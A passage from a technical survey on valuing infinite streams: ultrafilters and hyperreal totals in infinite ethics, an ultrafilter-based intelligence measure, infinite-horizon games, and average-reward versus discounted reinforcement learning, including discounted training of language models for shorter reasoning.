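One trivial way to satisfy these rules is to pick a position, such as 7, and call a set large exactly when it contains 7. A *free* ultrafilter rules this out by making every set with just one position small. Every finite set is then small, and every set missing only finitely many positions is large. The rules require exactly one of the set of even positions and the set of odd positions to be large, but they do not determine which. If the even positions are large, then so is exactly one of the sets 2, 6, 10, ... and 4, 8, 12, ..., and the choices continue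 without end.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) describes two ways to think about "large" that seem to conflict. If "large" means "almost all positions", the third rule is obvious, but the fourth is odd because neither the even nor the odd numbers are almost all numbers. The fourth rule is obvious if "large" means "enough votes to win an election", but then the third is odd because two majorities of 60% may share only 20% of the voters. Free ultrafilters satisfy both rules, but nobody can give an explicit example of one. Their existence depends on the axiom of choice, as does the existence of the complete rankings that Zame and Lauwers studied.

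### An infinite total that registers one unit

Hyperreal numbers are built from sequences of real numbers. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree on a large set of positions, and one hyperreal is greater than another if its sequence is greater on a large set. Any two hyperreals are comparable because exactly one of three sets is large: the positions where the first sequence is greater, those where it is smaller, and those where the two are equal. Addition and multiplication work term by term.

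The sequence 5, 5, 5, ... stands for the ordinary number 5. The sequence 1, 2, 3, ... stands for an infinite number called ω, which is greater than every real number because the sequence eventually exceeds each of them. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... stands for 1/ω, which is positive but smaller than every positive real number.

The total of a stream is the hyperreal that its partial sums stand for:

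| Stream | Partial sums | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | ω |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, ... | 2, 4, 6, 8, ... | 2ω |
| 1, 0, 1, 1, ... | 1, 1, 2, 3, ... | ω − 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, ... | 1, 3, 6, 10, ... | ω(ω + 1)/2 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ... | 1 − 1/2^ω |

In the third row, one person's loss of 1 lowers an infinite total by exactly 1 but doesn't change the long-run average. Strong Pareto holds because raising any term by c raises every partial sum from that term onward by c, and so raises the total by c. Finite anonymity also holds, because reordering finitely many terms doesn't change the partial sums after the last reordered term.

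Fleurbaey and Michel had already used hyperreal totals for streams of welfare in 2003. In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord recalls suggesting the idea to Bostrom in 2004 and credits the economist Marcus Pivato with exploring it rigorously in a 2008 working paper. Ord's paper extends the idea to integrals, gambles and space.

### The value of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ...

The partial sums of this series are 1, 0, 1, 0, .... If the set of odd positions is large, the partial sums agree with 1, 1, 1, ... on a large set, so the total is exactly 1. If the set of even positions is large, the total is exactly 0. Every partial sum S satisfies S(1 − S) = 0, so the total must satisfy it too, and no ultrafilter gives 1/2.

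Yet 1/2 is the limit of the averages of these partial sums, and also the limit of the discounted total as γ rises to 1. One argument for 1/2 starts by putting a 0 in front of the series. Adding 0 + 1 − 1 + 1 − ... term by term to the original gives 1 + 0 + 0 + ..., so if the original total is S, the postponed total is 1 − S. If the extra 0 made no difference, S would equal 1 − S, so S would be 1/2. With an ultrafilter, however, the extra 0 changes a total of 1 to 0 and a total of 0 to 1.

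The same choice determines how the alternating streams x = (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and y = (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) compare. If the odd positions are large, x is better by 1, and if the even positions are large, the two tie. Calling the even positions large therefore has the same effect here as comparing the running totals only at even positions.

Either choice violates stationarity. If the odd positions are large, x beats y, but (0, x) and (0, y) tie because the lead is now 0, 1, 0, 1, .... If the even positions are large, x and y tie, but (0, x) beats (0, y).

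Ord considers leaving such totals undefined or committing to one ultrafilter, but prefers to assert only what holds under every free ultrafilter. For example, the series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... has partial sums 1, −1, 2, −2, ..., so its total is either (ω + 1)/2 or −ω/2, depending on the ultrafilter. Under every free ultrafilter the total is infinite, and adding 7 to one term raises it by 7, but its sign varies and is therefore indeterminate. Ord also suggests averaging over all ultrafilters. If half of them make the odd positions large, the average for this series is 1/4. Discounting gives the same number, since 1 − 2γ + 3γ² − ... = 1/(1 + γ)², which tends to 1/4 as γ approaches 1. The same averaging would give 1/2 for 1 − 1 + 1 − .... Ord leaves open how to define such an average properly.

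Requiring agreement among all free ultrafilters gives the same ranking as the overtaking criterion. If the lead of u over v is negative at infinitely many dates, that set of dates counts as large under some free ultrafilter, and u ranks lower under it. So u is at least as good as v under every free ultrafilter exactly when its lead is never negative from some date on. Ord accepts that overtaking is simpler for anyone who wants only a ranking. The hyperreal totals also measure how much better one stream is, and one can multiply that difference by a probability.

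### Delays and reorderings

Putting c in front of a stream u causes a loss of u_ω − c, where u_ω is the hyperreal represented by the sequence of u's terms. Fair compensation for a delay is therefore the stream's value on whichever dates the ultrafilter counts, which for x is 1 or 0. For Jonsson and Voorneveld, it was the long-run average.

Postponing 1, 2, 3, ... by one period, with a 0 in front, lowers its total by ω. Ord defends this on the grounds that the new stream, 0, 1, 2, ..., is also what remains after taking 1 from every period of the old one, so any version of Pareto must rank it lower. This defence works for streams that never fall. But postponing 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... lowers the first period and raises every later one, so Pareto does not rank the two streams, yet the total still drops by 1/2^ω. Ord describes this as a kind of infinitesimal impatience. Rounding finite totals to the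 nearest real number removes it.

Reordering infinitely many outcomes can change the total by an infinite amount. Job schedule A (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) totals ω/2 rounded up, and schedule B (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, ...) totals ω/3 rounded up, so A is better by about ω/6.

Ord's forum post *Evaluating the infinite* (2025) presents this as one side of a dilemma. A theory can hold that improving every part improves the whole, or that reordering the parts never changes the value, but not both. Ord keeps the first principle. The dilemma does not extend to permutation invariance, since time-invariant overtaking satisfies both it and Strong Pareto by leaving A and B unranked. A theory therefore has to accept order dependence to compare such streams, but not to satisfy Pareto.

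### Pivato's totals without an order

Pivato (2011), in *Additive representation of separable preferences over infinite products*, constructs similar totals without putting the positions in a sequence, so the positions can be dates, people or possible states of the world. Ord adds up the first T terms for each T, whereas Pivato adds up the terms in each finite set of positions and uses an ultrafilter to specify which collections of finite sets are large. For any finite set M, the collection of all finite sets that contain M must be large.

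Accepting only the comparisons on which all such ultrafilters agree gives time-invariant overtaking. The totals under a single ultrafilter, however, can vary more than before. Finite sets can contain any surplus of odd or even positions, so 1 − 1 + 1 − ... can total any whole number, or an infinite one.

Pivato assumes finite anonymity and *separability*, which means that positions where two options agree don't affect how the options compare. His main result is that any ranking with these properties compares options that differ in only finitely many positions by assigning a value to what happens at each position and adding up the differences.

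These values need not be real numbers, but they must belong to an *ordered group*, a collection of things that can be added, subtracted and compared, where adding the same thing to both sides never changes a comparison. Lists of numbers compared entry by entry, like words in a dictionary, form such a group. Pivato shows that even leximin, which gives priority to the worst off, fits this form. Each person at a given level contributes −1 to that level's tally, and the tallies are compared starting from the lowest level. The values can be real numbers exactly when enough repetitions of any improvement outweigh any other improvement.

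Pivato adds a continuity condition to cover options that differ in infinitely many positions. Suppose we keep the terms of x and y in a finite set of positions and give both the same terms everywhere else. If x is then at least as good as y for a large collection of such sets, whatever the common terms are, the condition requires x to be at least as good as y overall. A similar condition covers strict preference. With the continuity condition, the ranking must compare hyperreal-style totals, which excludes ranking by long-run average. But the condition itself refers to an ultrafilter, so the theorem does not determine which one to use.

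The ultrafilter can be chosen so that some infinite reorderings don't affect the evaluation. If only finite sets made up of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, ... count, swapping the members of every pair changes no total, and the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ... becomes (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + ... = 0. If the sets instead consist of position 1 and some of the pairs {2, 3}, {4, 5}, ..., the series becomes 1 + (−1 + 1) + ... = 1. No ultrafilter can make the evaluation unaffected by both kinds of swap, because Askell's argument would then make x as good as a copy of itself with one term lowered.

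### Space and chance

When value is spread through space, Ord adds up the value within distance 1, 2, 3, ... of a chosen origin. A universe with a constant density ρ of value then has a total of (4/3)πρω³, which is ρ times the hyperreal volume of a sphere of radius ω.

As with expansionism, the result depends on the choice of origin. In the two worlds with happy people to the right or to the left of 0 on a line, both totals are ω when measured from 0, but they are ω + 5 and ω − 5 when measured from 5. Ord considers this a more serious problem for space than for time, because most people think space has no privileged starting point. He says the method needs substantial further work before it can handle a physically realistic universe, and he sees no way to apply it to a set of people without using their locations. Pivato's construction can be applied without locations, but more of its comparisons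 depend on the ultrafilter.

Combining dimensions also causes trouble, because two worlds can have the same total even though one is worse at every moment. A world worth ω at every moment ought to have a total of ω × ω = ω². The stream 1, 3, 5, ... has only a finite value at each moment, but its partial sums are 1, 4, 9, ..., so its total is also ω².

With gambles, the order of summation matters even when every payoff is positive. In the St. Petersburg game, adding toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ω. Adding by size of payoff, one unit at a time, gives only log₂ω rounded down, because so few whole numbers are possible prizes. Ord uses the second method, but it doesn't scale properly, since doubling every prize gives 2 less than double the original value. He proposes instead to add the prizes by probability, from the worst results to the best.

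### Replies to Ord

Ben West, who had earlier welcomed Jonsson's criterion, replied to Ord's post by sketching an argument that every reasonable way of aggregating people's welfare is equivalent to adding up hyperreal utilities. He assumes that the method of aggregation has the structure of an ordered group. He then uses a theorem of Hans Hahn to represent each value as a list of real numbers, one for each "size of infinity", and compares the lists starting with the largest size. A list h0, h1, h2, ... becomes the hyperreal h0 + h1ω + h2ω² + .... If no value is infinitely larger than another, the utilities are ordinary real numbers and the result is classical utilitarianism.

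West notes that some technical details need work and that the group structure is open to dispute, because it requires every population to have an opposite that exactly cancels it. The step to infinite populations also has a gap, because a group determines the sum of any finite number of its members but not of infinitely many. Pivato needed his continuity condition, and with it an ultrafilter, for this step.

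Another commenter asked why Ord should still care about expected values. The usual justification relies on a continuity axiom, under which no outcome is infinitely better than another, and Ord's theory violates it. Ord answered that the axiom is plainly false for infinite values and that he expects there is another justification. Michael St Jules thought dropping the continuity axiom would lead to lists of utilities in order of priority, and that a version of the independence axiom for infinitely many outcomes would also rule out games like St. Petersburg.

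The discussion resumed in 2026, when Marginal Revolution's *On infinite ethics* described the proposal as solving some problems while creating others, including an underdetermined choice of ultrafilter. Schmied, in *A personal update on infinite ethics*, defends the dependence on order. Two sets have the same cardinal number if their members can be paired off, and a reordering pairs off a set with itself. Anyone who wants ∞ + 1 to be more than ∞ has already given up cardinal numbers as a measure of value, so Schmied thinks they should not expect value to stay the same under every reordering. Moving the origin is another infinite reordering, so he sees the problem it raises as a consequence of the same choice. His argument explains why a reordering may change the total, but not why the change should depend on earlier welfare or welfare near some chosen point.

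A reader of Schmied's essay objected that, under the theory, making everyone worse off and then rearranging them can count as an improvement. For example, if each term in schedule B is one person's welfare, taking 0.1 from everyone and then rearranging them in the pattern of schedule A raises the total from about 0.33ω to about 0.4ω.

Another objection there compares these streams:

u = (1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, ...), v = (−1, 1, −2, 2, −3, 3, ...).

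If the even positions are large, both totals are 0. Putting a 0 in front of both streams changes the totals to ω/2 and −ω/2, so a tie becomes an infinite difference. If the odd positions are large, the extra 0 turns an infinite difference into a tie. The reader complained that a theory meant to avoid discounting gives an infinite difference where discounting would give a finite one, only because u has the good things earlier. The limit-discounted criterion has a similar consequence, since the discounted lead of u is 2/((1 − γ)(1 + γ)²), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1. If welfare is bounded, though, an extra 0 can change the hyperreal difference between two streams by only a finite amount.

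### Environments as voters

Alexander uses ultrafilters to compare agents rather than streams. Legg and Hutter had scored agents by weighting environments according to the length of their descriptions. Alexander instead treats each environment as a voter that favours whichever agent earns more total reward in it. By Arrow's theorem, if there are finitely many voters, any rule that respects unanimity and compares each pair of candidates independently of the others makes one voter a dictator. In 1972 Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed that rules without a dictator exist when there are infinitely many voters, and that these rules correspond to free ultrafilters.

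Under Alexander's definition, agent A is more intelligent than agent B if A earns more in a large set of environments. He assumes that agents and environments involve no chance and that total rewards converge. For any two agents, either one is more intelligent or they are equally intelligent, and the ranking is transitive. If one environment were a dictator, it alone would determine the ranking, and an agent could match any other by following the right fixed sequence of actions, regardless of what it observes.

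The size of a win doesn't count, so earning 10,000 more is no better than earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by noting that every environment has a counterpart with the same structure in which the rewards are 10,000 times as large.

He proves several results about combinations of agents. Suppose a team acts like A if its first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. If A beats A′ and B beats B′, this team beats the corresponding team made from A′ and B′. The proof uses the fact that either the set of environments with an even first observation or the set with an odd one is large. If the even set is large, the teams act like A and A′ throughout it, so the first team wins because A beats A′.

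For the same reason, a team is always exactly as intelligent as one of its members. Suppose A scores 1 in every even environment and 0 in every odd one, while B does the reverse. If the set of even environments is large, their team only ties with A, even though it scores 1 everywhere. The definition therefore violates Strong Pareto over environments. Hyperreal totals avoid this because the ultrafilter is applied to running totals, which include every earlier gain. Alexander remarks that a contrived reference machine could have nearly the same effect on Legg and Hutter's measure by giving odd environments very little weight.

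Alexander also considers agents that stop acting once they have earned a certain amount. If rewards are never negative and doing nothing earns 0, stopping early can never make an agent more intelligent. If rewards can be negative, whether it does should depend on how much risk one accepts, and Alexander suggests that the choice of ultrafilter can represent such hidden parameters. He leaves open whether his results hold for more practical measures.

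### Games beyond the finite horizon

Sakahara and Sato (2025), in *Extending Games beyond the Finite Horizon*, study games with τ rounds, where τ is larger than any ordinary finite number. They use an alternative set theory instead of ultrafilters. They show that how players add up payoffs can change which agreements are stable.

In their version of the centipede game, player 1 can stop or continue, and then player 2 has the same choice. If both continue, each gets 2 and a new round begins. If player 1 stops, neither gets anything more. If player 2 stops, player 2 gets 3 and player 1 loses 1. If the number of rounds is finite, player 2 would stop in the last one, so player 1 would stop first. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round in turn, so player 1 stops at once.

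With τ rounds, continuing to the end gives each player 2τ, while stopping at the last moment gives player 2 a total of 2τ + 1. Under the simple sum, both totals count as infinity, so player 2 gains nothing by stopping, and continuing throughout is an equilibrium. Under overtaking, the difference of 1 counts, and stopping immediately is the only equilibrium. Hyperreal totals would also differ by 1. Cooperation here depends on ∞ + 1 = ∞, the feature of infinite arithmetic that Ord wants to remove.

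Average payoffs support equilibria that overtaking does not. Suppose a chain store faces a possible competitor in each of τ towns and threatens to fight anyone who enters, although fighting costs it more than cooperating. Under overtaking, competitors always enter and the chain never fights. With averages, there is an equilibrium in which nobody enters, because fighting in a single town has no noticeable effect on the chain's average payoff.

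The simple sum also depends on which payoff counts as zero. Suppose that in each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 if they stay silent and 1 if they confess, while a lone confessor gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Permanent silence can then be an equilibrium, because its total is already infinite. If we subtract 4 from every payoff, the total for permanent silence becomes minus infinity, while a player who always confesses to a silent partner totals 0, so the equilibrium disappears. The subtraction doesn't affect overtaking, which uses only the differences between payoffs.

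## Long-run objectives for reinforcement learning, 1993 to now

In reinforcement learning, an agent doesn't know the probabilities and rewards of its decision process and has to find a good policy from experience. Most of the theorems so far compare policies whose rewards are already known. A learning agent has to estimate those rewards, so the choice of limit also affects how much data it needs and whether it can ever know that it has found the best policy.

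### Learning without a discount factor

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that keeps returning to a junction. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of 2 at the fifth step. If both routes take five steps, the average reward per step is 0.2 on the left and 0.4 on the right. But an agent with discount factor γ multiplies the right route's reward by γ⁴ when it chooses at the junction, so it always goes left if γ is below about 0.84.

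In 1993 Anton Schwartz published R-learning, the first reinforcement learning algorithm for average reward. It keeps an estimate ρ of the average reward and an estimate Q(s, a) of the relative value of each action a in each state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) a little towards

r − ρ + (the highest Q available in s′).

Instead of discounting, R-learning subtracts ρ, its estimate of the policy's average reward, from each reward. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) explains that R-learning updates ρ only after actions that the current policy recommends. Exploratory actions would otherwise distort the estimate.

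At the junction, the agent values each route by its reward minus ρ for every step the route takes. An agent that has always gone left has a ρ of 0.2, so the left route is worth 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0 and the right route 2 − 5 × 0.2 = 1. Once it has tried the right route often enough to learn this, it switches. Its ρ then rises to 0.4, which makes the right route worth 0 and the left route −1, so it has no reason to switch back.

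If actions take different lengths of time, the average reward has to be total reward divided by total time. For example, an agent that earns 10 in one hour and then 10 over the next nine hours averages 2 per hour, whereas the mean of the two hourly rates is about 5.6.

Without discounting, errors are harder to remove. Suppose every value estimate is 10 too high. With γ = 0.9, updating all the estimates once leaves them 9 too high, the next update leaves them 8.1 too high, and so on. With average reward they stay 10 too high, because adding the same constant to every value gives another solution of the same equations. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) states more generally that the average-reward update for evaluating a policy doesn't shrink errors under any measure of their size. To fix this, the paper adds a condition that the true values must satisfy in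 the long run, such as that the bias averages 0 over the states the policy visits.

In 1996, Sridhar Mahadevan tested R-learning on a grid world and a simulated robot. With careful tuning it could outperform discounted learning, but it was sensitive to how the agent explored and could get stuck in a poor cycle. He also found that the average-reward algorithms of the time could not reliably find the policies with the highest bias among those with the highest average reward.

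### Why the discount factor can drop out

Naik and colleagues argue for average reward with an identity that connects it to discounting. Suppose a policy spends a share d(s) of its time in state s in the long run, wherever it starts. Let r(s) be its expected reward in s and v(s) its discounted value from s, so that

v(s) = r(s) + γ × (the expected value of v in the next state).

Now average both sides over all states, using the shares d(s) as weights. The average of r(s) is the policy's average reward, g. Let V be the average of v(s). If the current state has the long-run distribution d, so does the next state, which means that the average of v in the next state is also V. Therefore

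V = g + γV, and so V = g/(1 − γ).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every policy, so ranking policies by V gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, for any discount factor.

At the junction with γ = 0.5, the two ways of using discounted values give opposite results:

| | Average reward | Discounted value from the junction | Discounted value averaged over the route |
|---|---|---|---|
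| Always left | 0.2 | 1.03 | 0.4 |
| Always right | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.8 |

The values at the five positions on the left route are 1.03, 0.06, 0.13, 0.26 and 0.52, which average 0.4. The right route has the same values doubled, in a different order. The left route looked better only because of when in the cycle its reward arrives, and averaging over the whole route removes that effect.

The argument works for any discount weights that depend only on the delay and have a finite total W, not just geometric ones, and it gives V = gW. Hyperbolic weights such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... have an infinite total, so the identity doesn't apply to them.

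The identity compares whole policies, each averaged over the states it leads to. A standard discounted algorithm compares actions within one state, so the identity does not imply that it maximises average reward. At the junction, for example, the algorithm still goes left when γ is 0.5. Naik and colleagues make this point and add that an algorithm could maximise V directly, in which case γ would affect how it learns but not its objective.

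One argument against discounting applies when an agent cannot represent every policy. Suppose an agent alternates between rooms X and Y but can't tell them apart, so it has to behave the same way in both. One action gives a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, and the other gives 0 in X and 1.2 in Y. At γ = 0.8, the first action has the higher discounted value from X (2.78 against 2.67) and the second has the higher value from Y (3.33 against 2.22). No available policy is best from both rooms, so discounting alone doesn't determine which one the agent should learn. The second action has the higher average reward, 0.6 per step against 0.5.

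Fixing where the agent starts would also settle the matter. Naik and colleagues reject this because it gives too much importance to the early part of an endless future. Their objection is a judgement about what matters, and it is reasonable for a router or a thermostat. But under the identity, a state that the agent leaves for good has a weight of 0, so a disaster that happens only once does not affect the evaluation.

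### Choosing a large discount factor

A simpler response is to keep discounting and choose γ close to 1, though how close depends on the task. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has an example in which a discounting agent chooses a short trip to a printer over a longer but better trip whenever γ is below about 0.80. This threshold results if the printer trip gives a reward of 5 every 5 steps and the longer trip gives 20 every 10 steps.

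Discounting can also make an agent avoid a goal it could reach. In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), the five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no further costs, while staying at the start costs 1 per step forever. Staying has an infinite total cost, but for γ below about 0.916 its discounted cost is lower than that of reaching the goal.

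Schwartz showed that for any fixed discount factor γ below 1, there are tasks in which discounting leads to the wrong policy. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that each finite task has a range of γ, extending up to 1, that avoids this error, but the agent would need to know the task to work out where that range begins. Naik and colleagues also note that most algorithms for learning discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1.

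### How much data the best average takes

*Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) determines how many samples an agent needs to find a policy with nearly the best average reward. The agent has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The agent takes n samples for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and computes a policy for the estimated decision process.

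With S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best average, with probability at least 1 − δ, is proportional to

S · A · H · log(SA/δ)/ε².

Here H is an upper limit on the *span* of the optimal bias, the gap between its highest and lowest values. The span measures how much more the best starting state is worth than the worst. Zurek and Chen also proved that, when the span is at least 1, no method that fixes its number of samples in advance can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor. Halving the permitted error therefore takes four times as many samples.

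Their method uses a discount factor that depends on the amount of data:

1/(1 − γ) = √(nH/log(8SA/δ)).

For 10 states, 2 actions, H = 10 and a 5% risk of failure, γ is about 0.991 with 10,000 samples per state-action pair and 0.9991 with a million. A lower γ would ignore too much of the future, and a higher one would let errors in the estimated probabilities build up over too many steps. Here γ is only a setting of the algorithm, as Naik and colleagues recommend. The formula gives the rate at which data requirements grow and shouldn't be read as an estimate of how much data a real project needs. In this example, the proven bound on the error falls below 1, the full range of rewards, only after about 52 million samples per pair. Zurek and Chen did not try to reduce the constants.

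The agent can also solve the estimated process without discounting, by choosing that process's bias-optimal policy. The agent then doesn't need to know H, but the guarantee replaces H with the *diameter*. This is the expected time the best policy takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, and it is never smaller than the span.

### Choices that the agent cannot undo

These guarantees assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Yu and Heidt (2026) drop that assumption in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*. In a *multichain* process, an agent following a policy can end up permanently in one of several regions, and some regions may be better than others. For example, a robot that goes down a steep slope may be unable to climb back.

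Yu and Heidt's algorithm needs to know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. It first separates regions where the agent can always return to any state it leaves from states that the agent can only pass through. In each region, it learns the best average reward using a later method related to R-learning. It then treats the whole task as a choice between staying in a region and leaving it by a particular exit. The agent may need several runs, because one run may not provide data from both sides of an irreversible choice.

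The algorithm eventually finds policies with the best average from every state, but those policies can perform poorly early on. It inherits this weakness from an older planning method by Ohno. Yu and Heidt therefore developed two extensions, one designed only to find policies with nearly the best average and the other to find policies that also have nearly the highest bias. Both consistently improved early performance in their experiments.

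### Ties that no amount of data can confirm

Adding bias to the objective creates a different difficulty for learners. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example with two policies. One gets an immediate reward of 3 and earns 2 per step in the long run. The other gets no immediate reward and earns 2 + θ per step. The agent sees only noisy rewards and does not know θ.

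The second policy is better if θ is positive, because it has the higher average, and the first is better if θ is negative. If θ is exactly 0, the averages tie and the first policy is better because it has the higher bias. In that case, an agent that always picks the best policy for its current estimates will be wrong about half the time, however much data it has, because about half of its estimates of θ will be slightly above 0.

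Boone and Tuynman's algorithm treats averages that are close enough as equal. After t steps, its tolerance is t^(−1/4), while the noise in the estimates shrinks roughly like t^(−1/2). After 10,000 steps, the tolerance is 0.1 and the noise is on the order of 0.01. The tolerance eventually exceeds the noise, so if θ is 0, the agent settles on the first policy. If θ is not 0, the tolerance eventually falls below θ and the agent finds the policy with the higher average. Boone and Tuynman proved that the probability of error tends to 0 for average reward, bias and every stricter criterion up to Blackwell optimality, as long as the agent can get from any state to any other.

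But at θ = 0 the agent can never stop and certify its answer, even though only one policy is bias optimal, because no finite amount of data rules out a tiny positive θ. In general, an agent can stop with a certificate only if exactly one policy is *Bellman optimal*. A policy is Bellman optimal if no change of action in any state looks better, judged first by average reward and then by immediate reward plus bias. Whether the agent can stop doesn't depend on which of the criteria it uses.

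Zurek and Chen's agent avoids the problem by accepting any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, so a θ of one millionth makes no difference. However, the agent may choose the second policy and miss the immediate reward of 3.

### Training language models to give shorter answers

A discount can also express a preference for reaching a goal sooner. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* applies such a discount to language models that write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics question. A correct answer earns γ^K, where K is the number of tokens (roughly, pieces of words) in the reasoning, and a wrong answer earns 0.

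Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and its successful attempts take L steps on average. Its expected reward is then

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)) + terms in (1 − γ)² and higher powers.

As γ approaches 1, any difference in accuracy p outweighs any difference in length L, so length matters only between policies with the same accuracy. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the shortest successful attempts among the most accurate policies. The length of failed attempts doesn't matter, because they earn 0.

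The safe range for γ can be narrow. If one model is right 90% of the time using 200 tokens and another is right 89% of the time using 100, the second has the higher discounted reward unless γ is above about 0.99989.

The experiments used several models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and dataset, the researchers tried several discount factors. They kept only those that at least matched the accuracy of undiscounted training on the training questions, and from these they chose the one with the shortest answers. They then compared the two kinds of training on test questions:

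| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Olympiad | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

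The GSM8K and MATH figures are the most reliable because they are averages over three training runs with ten evaluations each. The large gain on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 questions. Overall, answers became 13% to 43% shorter with little loss of accuracy. In a separate test with a smaller model, stronger discounting shortened answers further but could make them less accurate, as the theory predicts.

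The discount applied only to reasoning tokens, because discounting whole responses lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point and sometimes led models to leave out required formatting or drop zeros from long numbers. Training also penalised large changes between updates, since a model that shortens its answers too quickly can forget how to reason. Discounted models got more attempts per question where necessary, so that training with and without the discount used similar amounts of text.

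### When one discount factor is not enough

Many researchers accept the *reward hypothesis*, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Whether that is true of long-run goals depends on how one adds up the rewards.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from preferences over *prospects*, each consisting of a starting state and a policy. Seven axioms describe a rational agent. The first four are the usual conditions for ranking gambles by expected utility. The others are specific to decisions over time:

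- **Irrelevance of unrealizable actions:** two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state are equally good there.
- **Dynamic consistency:** taking an action does not change how the agent ranks its plans for afterwards.
- **Horizon continuity:** the value of following policy Π for n steps and then switching to another policy Ω tends to the value of Π as n grows.

The axioms imply that the value U of taking action a in state s and then following a policy has the form

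U = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (the expected U from the next state).

This looks like ordinary discounting, except that the discount factor Γ can depend on the state and action. It can exceed 1 for some states and actions, as long as the future is discounted in the long run.

In Pitis's cliff example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three paths. It can jump down one level at a time but never climb back. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, the middle path 0, and the high path 50. Suppose an agent on the middle path gets a value of 80 if it jumps to the low path at once and 70 if it takes one more step first. For an agent on the high path, going down to the low path as fast as possible is worth 70, or 60 with one extra step.

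With γ = 0.9, the reward for each step on the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever is worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The reward for each step on the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3, so staying there forever is worth −30. Pitis reports these values, which rank the middle path above the high one. This reverses the original preference, as does every other fixed γ.

A factor Γ that varies between paths fits all the numbers. On the middle path, each step has reward 0 and Γ = 0.875, so waiting before the jump is worth 0.875 × 80 = 70 and staying forever is worth 0. On the high path, each step has reward 25 and Γ = 0.5, so waiting is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 and staying forever is worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50.

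Pitis also proved that for any fixed γ, one can choose rewards that give the right optimal policy and the right value for it. In the cliff example, an agent with such rewards correctly heads for the low path. But if it can't find the best policy, it may choose wrongly between worse ones, as it does between the middle and high paths. A fixed discount is therefore riskier for agents that learn imperfectly.

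### Where average reward breaks continuity

Average reward satisfies all of Pitis's axioms except horizon continuity, at least for policies whose averages converge. It also has the required form, with R = 0 and Γ = 1, because taking one action first doesn't change the long-run average of what follows.

The last axiom fails, for example, when Π is working forever for 1 per step and Ω is idling forever for 0. Working for n steps and then idling has a long-run average of 0 however large n is, so its value doesn't approach 1, the value of working forever, as n grows.

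Using bias to break ties in average reward makes finite stretches count again, but it violates the standard continuity axiom for gambles. The axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A has an average of 1, while B and C both have an average of 0 but B has the higher bias. Any gamble with a positive chance of A has a positive average, so it is better than B, and a gamble with no chance of A is just C, which is worse than B. A single number cannot represent this ranking, so the designer has to give the agent either two numbers in order of priority or an exchange rate between them.

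### From finite histories to endless ones

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. It defines a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. The first four axioms (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity) guarantee a utility for every history, but the reward for a step might still depend on everything that came before it.

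The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, removes that dependence. Putting the same step t in front of two histories must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on t. If the factor is 1 and two histories are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them comes after an extra step t. Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking satisfies the five axioms exactly when its utility u has the form

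u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

To derive this, let one of the two histories be empty, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of the single step t. The axiom then gives u(t followed by h) − r(t) = γ(t)(u(h) − 0).

The theorem covers only finite histories, so comparing policies that run forever requires a further assumption. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, for some N and every n ≥ N, the first policy's history of n steps is at least as good as the second's. When γ(t) = 1 for all t, this is the overtaking criterion from growth economics, applied to expected rewards.

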